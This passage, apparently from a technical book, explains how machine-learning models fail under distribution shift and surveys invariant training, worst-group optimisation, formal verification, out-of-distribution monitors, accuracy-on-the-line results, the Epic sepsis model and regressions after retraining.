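More data of the same kind may not help. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training data from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, the spread between random seeds grew by 37%. The seed mattered less when they went to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings. At 460 hours, the seed affected measures of fairness more than a large change in the model's design did in 23 of 30 comparisons, but at 960 hours this was true in only 6. The researchers could not establish how much of the improvement came from variety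 and how much from quantity.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue that scale cannot supply all the missing information, because the right feature depends on the task. A bird recogniser should use shape and ignore the background, but colour is a sensible feature for recognising traffic signs. If colour and shape always go together in the data, someone has to tell the developers which one matters or collect examples where they differ. Teney and colleagues also trained several models to answer questions about images while forcing them to use different features. Three of the models gave the same answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the images.

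Developers therefore need to know which shortcuts to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) partly automates the search for shortcuts that text classifiers might learn. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, it also writes a short test for whether a text contains it. Developers could use these tests to find or write examples in which relying on the pattern would give the wrong label, but only for patterns that the language model has proposed.

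## The case for constraints and checks that do not come from labels

If several rules fit the labels, developers need another way to narrow the choice, or a way to limit the damage when a model learns the wrong one. Some researchers train models to rely on features that work equally well in every place the data came from. Others prove that a trained network's outputs stay within limits, or add a monitor that hands control to a simpler system when an input looks unfamiliar.

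These researchers all accept that labels are needed to produce a capable model, but they think predictability has to come from other sources.

### Features that hold in every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that separates data by source. Each source is called an environment, and the method aims to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

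The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. Let $f$ be the model's score before its conversion to a probability, $R_e$ the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ a multiplier that stays at 1. Training minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The slope in the second term shows whether the model would do better in that environment if it were more confident or less confident. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

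Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs from two countries. The ground (grass or sand) matches the animal in 90% of photographs from the first country and 80% from the second. Many photographs are blurred, so shape gives the right answer only 80% of the time in both. A model that relies on the ground with 85% confidence is underconfident in the first country and overconfident in the second. Its slopes are −0.087 and +0.087, so it incurs a penalty. A model that relies on shape with 80% confidence has a slope of zero in both countries and incurs none. The ground model has the lower ordinary loss (0.85 against 1.00, summed over the countries), but the shape model has the lower total of loss and penalty once $\lambda$ exceeds about 10.

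*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM prefers an invariant rule that generalises worse. It also points out that a rule can be invariant in the population without looking invariant in a sample. In the example, the shape model might by chance be right in 82% of the photographs collected in one country and 78% in the other, and it would then be penalised too.

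### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, divides the training examples into groups and minimises the average loss of the group that is doing worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \text{loss}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested the method on three tasks with known shortcuts. For one task, they pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

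| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group training, standard settings | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The table gives accuracy on the worst group. With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, so worst-group training had almost no loss left to reduce. Stopping early prevented this, but average accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Early stopping didn't help by itself. A bird network trained the ordinary way and stopped early got only 6.7% of its worst group right.

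The method requires someone to label each bird's background as well as its type, and to suspect in advance that the background matters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that if one group has much noisier labels than the others, the model may memorise that group's labelling errors.

Choosing the groups by country instead would not solve the cow and camel problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst group's loss is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of all the groups' losses. In both countries, the ground predicts the label at least as accurately as shape does, so no weighting would make shape more accurate on average. Worst-group training would need cows on sand as a separate group.

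### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests whether such methods beat ordinary supervised training when each method gets the same network, data and tuning effort. Its test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image collections, each with several sources, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one source, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every source, training 45,900 networks in total.

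Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and worst-group training 65.5%. The best of the eight alternatives reached 67.2%. Ordinary training beat the published results for specialised methods on four collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

This is strong evidence that earlier papers compared their methods with weak versions of ordinary training. It is weaker evidence against worst-group training as Sagawa and colleagues used it, because DomainBed grouped examples by source rather than by combination of label and shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result does not refute earlier work.

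Their results for the coloured digits show that choosing a method's settings, such as $\lambda$, can require labels from the new conditions. When the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used labelled data from the test source, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore find a better rule, but only with settings chosen using those labels. A developer who has such labels could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about cartoons, for which the easiest solution would be to label a few.

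*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found much the same for older methods on the coloured digits. Thirteen of them had average accuracies between 53.0% and 54.9%, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training. The paper's own method averaged 65.4%, and scored 59.9% where the colours were reversed, against 21.1% for ordinary training. The gain is large, but the method's inventors measured it themselves, on an artificial task.

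Each method assumes that something stays the same across sources, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test this assumption for an unseen source. Ordinary training has the same weakness, since it assumes the new source matches the old ones.

### Proving limits on a network's outputs

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated region, which avoids guessing about new sources. For example, in the cat flap's one-parameter model with $w = 0.5$, the probability of "cat" always rises with the ear score. It is 0.72 at a score of 1.9 and 0.74 at 2.1, so these two calculations prove that it stays between those values for every score in between.

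The output of a larger network does not rise or fall so simply, so a verifier calculates bounds layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds these together. The sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, so the simplest method gives bounds of −4 and 4 for the output. The output is actually twice the first input, so it always lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method therefore can't prove that the output stays below 3, but a method that tracks how each value depends on the original inputs can.

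When the bounds are too loose, an incomplete verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier splits the region into smaller parts and checks each one, splitting further as needed, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The best-known verified networks come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible turn advice. A property might state that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. With only five inputs, one region can cover a large range of encounters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP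 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

The networks in that competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of the properties to be checked for it covered changes to a single pixel of one photograph. Networks with more complicated operations were much smaller. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

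The preprint *Veriphi* (2026) reports verifying a logistics model with 105.8 million parameters on 4 of 10 sampled problems, for changes of up to 5%. With so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Language models are even harder to verify because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which treats the model as a black box may have to check every text in the worst case. The paper therefore recommends proving properties only for sets of texts with a definite structure, such as those that follow a fixed grammar.

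Verifiers can also be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. Three other tools gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool that relies on sampling and does not claim to give proofs. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for a borderline input on the computer that runs the network.

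### Provable properties and wanted ones

A company that sells driverless cars would like to prove that its network detects pedestrians. The proof would need a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write such a definition, and a company that had one could use it in place of the network.

Researchers prove a substitute property. For an object detector in the 2026 competition, the property was that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object after small changes to the pixels of a given image. This rules out some strange failures, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different photograph. Even a photograph of the same pedestrian taken from one step to the left would differ in far more pixels, and by far larger amounts, than the proof allows. The proof also depends on a label, because someone has to say what the original image shows.

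Another approach describes images by a few meaningful numbers. In one set of problems in the competition, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This is much nearer to what a car maker wants, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and it learned to draw them from data.

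Some desired properties are easier to define. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and properties that specify how the estimate should change when certain readings rise or fall. Engineers can write such properties from their knowledge of wear, without labelling any examples.

A network can meet a safety property and still be useless. For example, a drug-dosing network that always recommends a dose of zero never exceeds the maximum dose. *Vancomycert* (2026) trained a dosing network to meet a formal specification but did not evaluate how good its doses were, because the aim was to show that such training is possible. Evaluating the doses would require patient records or expert judgements, which are labels.

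### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check each input while the system runs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued during the COVID-19 pandemic that learned systems handled change badly and were "not even good at noticing" it. Researchers have since built many detectors for out-of-distribution inputs.

A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. The simplest score is 1 minus the model's highest probability, so an animal the cat flap rates 55% cat scores 0.45 and one it rates 99% cat scores 0.01. Another common score is the distance between the new input and the nearest training example, measured using the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. Developers then set a threshold, often so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs.

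According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), researchers usually report either the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at this 95% threshold or the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one.

A detector's performance depends heavily on how different the unfamiliar inputs are from the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of tests for detectors, separates near cases from far ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near cases include photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other categories but a similar style. The far cases include handwritten digits and pictures of textures. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) describes near cases as harder and notes that most earlier research had tested far ones. Good published results may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector handles near cases. The cat flap's owner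 cares more about a near case, such as a fox, than a far one, such as a covered lens.

As with the disease test in the clinic, most warnings are false when the event is rare. If 100 of 10,000 visitors are unfamiliar animals, and the detector catches 60 of them, 60 of its warnings are correct. At the 95% threshold, it also rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar visitors, so only about 11% of all its warnings are correct.

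A detector is learned even when it adds no parameters, because its scores come from a trained network and its threshold from a sample of data. If the network has learned to use only ear shape, a fox and a cat with the same ears produce the same internal numbers, and a detector that measures distances between those numbers cannot separate them. The detector may therefore lack the same features that the labels failed to teach the network. Some detectors also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. OpenOOD v1.5 keeps these separate from the unfamiliar inputs used for testing, for the same reason that developers hold out labelled examples.

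This matters when developers estimate the safety of the whole system. Suppose a network fails dangerously in one case in 1,000, and its monitor misses 1% of unfamiliar inputs in tests. If the monitor also misses 1% of the network's dangerous failures, they go undetected in one case in 100,000. If it misses half of them because they look familiar, the rate is one in 2,000. Developers need labelled failures to find out which figure is closer.

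### Fallbacks and fixed limits

A warning is useful only if something safer can take over. A system can use conformal prediction to decide when to fall back, doing so whenever the set of possible answers is too large. The cat flap can stay closed, and the tool for spacing aircraft on approach can return to its conservative calculation. Falling back is harder for a car, because stopping suddenly in a fast lane is dangerous, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Engineers therefore have to work out which situations the fallback controller can recover from, and make the system switch to it while recovery is still possible.

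Fixed limits do not need to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, its brakes respond after half a second, and they then slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 26.25 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. A rule could apply the brakes whenever the radar measures a stationary obstacle within 27 metres, whatever the network recommends. The rule works the same way for a pedestrian, a fallen tree or an object that nobody has ever labelled.

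Its guarantee depends on the numbers in the calculation. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the same car needs about 64 metres to stop. The radar also has to detect the obstacle without reacting to every bridge and road sign. If the maker replaces the radar with a camera and a network that estimates distance, the limit is only as reliable as that network, and the maker needs labelled distances to train and test it.

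## Does a test score hold when conditions change?

Constraints and monitors matter most if a model's test score doesn't hold when conditions change. Researchers can check whether it holds by testing the same models, without retraining them, on two labelled test sets, one from the training source and one from elsewhere. The two scores have been closely related for some changes and almost unrelated for others. In a few experiments, models that scored better on the first set tended to score worse on the second.

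### A second ImageNet test

The mildest change is a new test set built by the same procedure as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the original images. They gave online workers instructions close to the original ones, then reviewed the labels themselves and removed mistakes.

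Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points across models published over a decade. The best model fell from 83% to 72%. The margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. The models' ranking hardly changed, though.

Each point gained on the old test set brought about 1.1 points on the new one. If developers had tuned their models to quirks of the old set, later models should have gained little on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that overuse of the old test set is an unlikely cause of the drop in scores, although they can't rule out that it caused a similar drop for every model.

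The researchers suspect that the new images are slightly harder. During labelling, at least ten workers saw each image and selected it if they thought it showed the named object. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, that differed in how often workers had selected the images.

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
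|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the labelling process therefore changed accuracy by 14 points. It can't fully explain the lower accuracy on the hardest new set, because workers selected the original images only 71% of the time, about as often as the images in that set.

The statistical guarantee for a frozen model covers only cases from the same source, so this result does not contradict it. But the researchers tried hard to copy the source, and accuracy on their new test was still 12 points lower. A company whose customers take their own photographs has less reason to assume that those photographs match its test set.

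### Forecasting the new score from the old one

The old score was still informative, because the new accuracies lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

The network ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old test and 67.0% on the new one, close to the 66.7% that the formula gives. This is a check on the fit, not a true forecast, because ResNet-152 was one of the models used to fit the line.

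Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines under many other changes, using more than 3,000 trained models. They trained varied models on data from one source, then plotted each model's score on held-out cases from that source against its score on cases from another.

A straight line in percentages breaks down at the extremes. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, for example, predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the old test. Miller and colleagues therefore converted accuracies to the probit scale, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With $\Phi^{-1}$ as the conversion, the line is

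$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v$$

Suppose the maker of the cat flap has two older models that score 84.1% and 93.3% on its usual photographs, but 69.1% and 84.1% on photographs taken in snow. On the probit scale, the usual scores are 1 and 1.5 and the snow scores are 0.5 and 1, so $u$ is 1 and $v$ is −0.5. If a new model scores 97.7% on the usual photographs, which is 2 on the probit scale, its forecast score for snow is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, or 93.3%. A real fit would use many more than two models.

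The table shows how well the line fitted for several changes in conditions. An $R^2$ of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line, and 0 means the old score does not help predict the new one.

| Training source | New test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The old test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
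| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The old test images with random noise | 0.44 |

Where models' accuracies on the original test and under new conditions fell close to a line, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images changed both accuracies but kept the model close to that line. More labels from the original source therefore improved both accuracies, but models with the same original score still lost about the same amount under the new conditions. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test suite that alters images by gradually increasing amounts, also found the two accuracies correlated in image classifiers, and attributed larger models' smaller drops to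 their higher accuracy on unaltered images.

Fitting the line requires labelled cases from the new conditions, and a developer who has those labels could test the new model on them directly. The line is more useful as evidence that raising a model's ordinary test score will also raise its score in other conditions. It also predicts only an average, so if the forecast for a model is 67%, its users can expect about 3,300 mistakes in 10,000 images but can't tell which images the model will get wrong.

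### Where the relation fails

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, used to test whether models can detect tumour tissue. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between a model's accuracy on the hospitals used in training and its accuracy on a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one. Much of the variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the underspecification that random seeds reveal does not fully explain it. Altering the training images more strongly reduced the spread but did not remove it.

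A simple mathematical case suggests when models' scores under the old and new conditions should fall on a line. Suppose the two categories form round clouds of points, and the new conditions move the clouds in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction almost never aligns with the features that a particular model relies on, so every model's accuracy falls in proportion and the line is nearly exact. The pattern fails if someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models, or if the change stretches the clouds more in some directions than in others. The noise experiment fits this account, since $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

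Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions in which the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the shifted test turns negative. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the label, and replaced many of the labels with wrong ones. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted test. When the labels were correct, the relation was positive, though the shortcut remained. When networks were trained on wrong labels without memorising them, it was weaker but still positive. The coloured digits gave a similar result, with a negative relation only at high rates of labelling error.

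Their explanation is that memorising mislabelled examples leaves small weights on many features irrelevant to the task, because the model has to use some detail that sets each mislabelled example apart from similar ones. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 such features. If new conditions shift every feature by 0.2 against its weight, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2, which reverses every decision made with a margin below 2. On familiar cases the same weights may do little harm because their effects mostly cancel out.

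More data can make this worse, because a larger collection contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with linear models and noisy labels, adding examples raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift. This should seriously concern developers who collect cheap labels and train until the loss is almost zero. It is weaker evidence about carefully labelled data, because the satellite experiment used a noise rate of 50%, while Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average of about 3% for well-known test sets.

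### Gaps in practical applications

Developers are more likely to face a new hospital, country or customer than a rebuilt test or artificial noise. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with changes of this kind, including the tissue, wildlife and satellite images that Miller and colleagues later used. On all ten, models trained the ordinary way did substantially worse after the change, and existing methods for handling such changes did not close the gap. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although it had trained on images from both.

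These results show that large gaps occur in realistic tasks, but not how common they are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where performance dropped a lot. They also list changes that caused little or no drop, such as using a car's object recogniser in new locations, or applying a model that judges how positive product reviews are to other product categories and later years. A change that looks important to a person may therefore make little difference to a model, while the rebuilt ImageNet test made a large difference to models despite looking like a minor change.

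### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for medical records, developed a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

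In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. On the ranking measure used in the pneumonia study, where guessing gives 0.5, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

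The two figures rest on different labels, so the model's poor fit to a new hospital may not be the only reason they differ. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and removed scores from after the clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

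The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later analysis of 77,000 Michigan patients that separates the effect of timing from the effect of place. The model scored 0.87 when the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model, the hospital and the patients were the same each time. The researchers suspect that the model's inputs, such as tests and treatments, reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Using this shortcut would have raised the model's score on a held-out test with Epic's original labels.

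The model's performance also depended on where it was used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the first version with results from 0.47 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several conditions.

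In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each tuned it beforehand. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were much closer to what outsiders measured than its figures for the first version had been. Counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

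This is good evidence that better labels and local data can make a developer's figure hold. Its one weakness is that the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. A given score also meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of the cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, the share of correct alerts varied from 13% to 26%.

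*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one locally trained copy of the second version on the same 198,494 visits at a Massachusetts hospital group, changing only the definition of sepsis used to label them. Across three established definitions, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the model scored 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. These scores vary nearly as much as those across the four health systems.

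### Decay over time

A frozen model's error rate can rise as the cases change. The satellite test includes several years of such change, and the tight line shows that models lost accuracy on it in a regular way.

Evidence from a model in a working hospital is more reassuring but covers a shorter period. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy on patients from January to May 2023 and scored it week by week from March to August 2024. They detected no decline, but each week contained only about 240 sepsis cases under the definition used in training, so they could have missed a small decline. Six months is also a short time for treatments or record-keeping habits to change.

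Checking whether a system's accuracy is falling takes a steady supply of labels. Measuring a 4% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 labelled cases, so the maker of the cat flap would have to label about 77,000 photographs a year to get a new estimate every week. This is easier for hospitals, because a patient's later records often show whether an alert was right.

### Large pretrained models and contaminated tests

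Pretraining makes it harder to separate familiar conditions from new ones, because the pretraining data may already include the "new" kind of case. Miller and colleagues compared models' accuracy under familiar and new conditions. Pretrained image models followed the same linear trend as other models on later satellite images, but a different one on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. They suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped with the wildlife photographs but were little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

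For language models, a good result under one change may be a poor guide to results under another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 128 labelled examples from one collection and tested the models on seven others. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from the SNLI collection. Guessing would score 50%.

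| Test collection | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 score within two points of each other on SNLI and MNLI. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, but on PAWS it does no better than guessing and OLMo2 leads by 20 points. A developer who had tested the models on only one of these collections could have picked either, depending on the collection.

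Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether success on one new collection goes with success on another, after accounting for the general improvement during training. At many points in training, they predicted the score on each new collection from the score on the training source, and recorded how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. For some pairs of collections these differences rose and fell together, and for others they moved in opposite directions. The same pair could show one pattern in one model and the reverse in another, and larger models were no more consistent. The study covers a single task and models much smaller than today's largest, so current systems may behave differently. It still gives good reason to distrust a claim of robustness based on a test on only one new collection.

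Contamination, where test questions are already in the training data, can also inflate a test score. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test from its training data. Its measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. A larger test set with the same share of memorised questions would reduce random error but not this 8-point overestimate.

Outsiders struggle to tell whether this has happened. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detection methods on their models, and most results were inconclusive, although they saw no sign that the models had memorised the tests outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching such a large collection was harder than the researchers expected.

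Testers can write new questions, much as Recht and colleagues collected new images. A lower score on the new questions could be due to contamination, but the questions could also be harder. Testing a model whose training ended before the old questions were published can help distinguish the two. If its score falls as much as the other models' scores, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

### Which predictions survive which change

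The model's outputs remain repeatable under all these changes because the model stays frozen. If testers have measured the error rate for each group separately, they can work out the overall rate for a new mix of cases. For example, the satellite model should be about 44% accurate on equal numbers of images from the Americas and Africa, if the images from each region resemble the tested ones.

If a model's error rate changes in a new place or a later period, it usually rises. Developers may still be able to forecast the new average error rate and choose the better model, as with the satellite images, but the tissue images show that they can't count on either. To find out whether they can, they need to label some cases from the new conditions. If the label has to change, as it did for sepsis, they also need to relabel the old test cases before the test score is useful to the people who will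 use the model.

Knowing in advance which cases will fail is harder in every one of these settings, because even the tightest line forecasts only an average.

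## Does retraining on failures remove them without causing others?

When a model does badly in new conditions, developers usually label the failures and retrain it. The new version may get the reported case right but still fail on similar ones. It may also get all of those right but fail on cases the old version handled. Developers need a separate test for each possibility.

Suppose the maker of the cat flap adds 100 photographs of foxes, labelled "not a cat", to its training data, including the one a customer complained about. The simplest test is to run the new version on that photograph. A correct answer is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the network has now trained on the photograph, and large networks can memorise even random labels.

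To test whether the flap now keeps foxes out in general, the maker needs fox photographs that it didn't use in training, preferably of other foxes in other gardens. If the new version is tested on 100 of these and gets them all right, the rule of three supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than 3% of foxes.

To look for new mistakes, the maker can run both versions on the same held-out photographs of other animals and compare the answers one by one. Comparing only the two error rates can miss new mistakes, because corrected ones offset them.

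### Negative flips

Suppose the old version gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong and the new version gets 4% wrong. The difference of 100 cases could come from 100 repairs and no new mistakes. It could also come from 300 repairs and 200 new mistakes:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips, which is 2.0% here. Negative flips make up 2.1% of the 9,500 cases that the old version got right.

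Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, propose two scores. The first is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right (9,300 out of 9,500, or 97.9%). The second is the share of the new version's mistakes that the old version also made (200 out of 400, or 50%). They recommend reporting both, because a very accurate new version can have a high first score even if most of its few mistakes are new.

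The new version in the example is better on average, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. When 500 answers change between right and wrong, an improvement of 100 cases has a margin of error of about 44. But anyone who had learned to rely on the old version in the 200 cases that the new one gets wrong is worse off, and so is any program built around the old version's mistakes.

### Why updates break cases that used to work

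Some flips occur even when developers change nothing except the random seed. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data. The models were right 70.5% of the time on average, but the second model in a pair got 5.5% of the first one's correct cases wrong. As the researchers compared more pairs, the number of test cases that had flipped at least once levelled off at about 800 out of 1,973. The models had low confidence in all but a few of these cases.

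Larger models behave similarly. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image recogniser trained on ImageNet from different starting values. Each was right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other introduces errors on about 5% of all test images without improving accuracy. A user who receives such an update sees the effects of the same underspecification that random seeds reveal.

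Adding correctly labelled data does not prevent new errors. When the researchers doubled the number of training images per category, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but the new version misclassified 4.0% of the test images that the old version had classified correctly. It must also have corrected about 8.9% of the test images, a little over two for each new error. Starting from the old version's parameters instead of from scratch reduced the share of newly misclassified images to 3.3%, but the error rate fell only to 24.9%.

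Adding new categories did more damage. A model that had learned 500 kinds of object was wrong on 19.3% of test images of those objects. After retraining on 1,000 kinds, it was wrong on 23.7% of the same images, and 8% of the images had gone from right to wrong. A cat-flap maker who adds "fox" as a separate answer should expect some new errors, since each new category is another way to misclassify a cat.

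Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates from one base model to another. Flips were more common when the update brought a smaller gain. The highest figures call for caution because, on tasks such as summarising a conversation, the score is continuous and even a slight drop counts as a flip.

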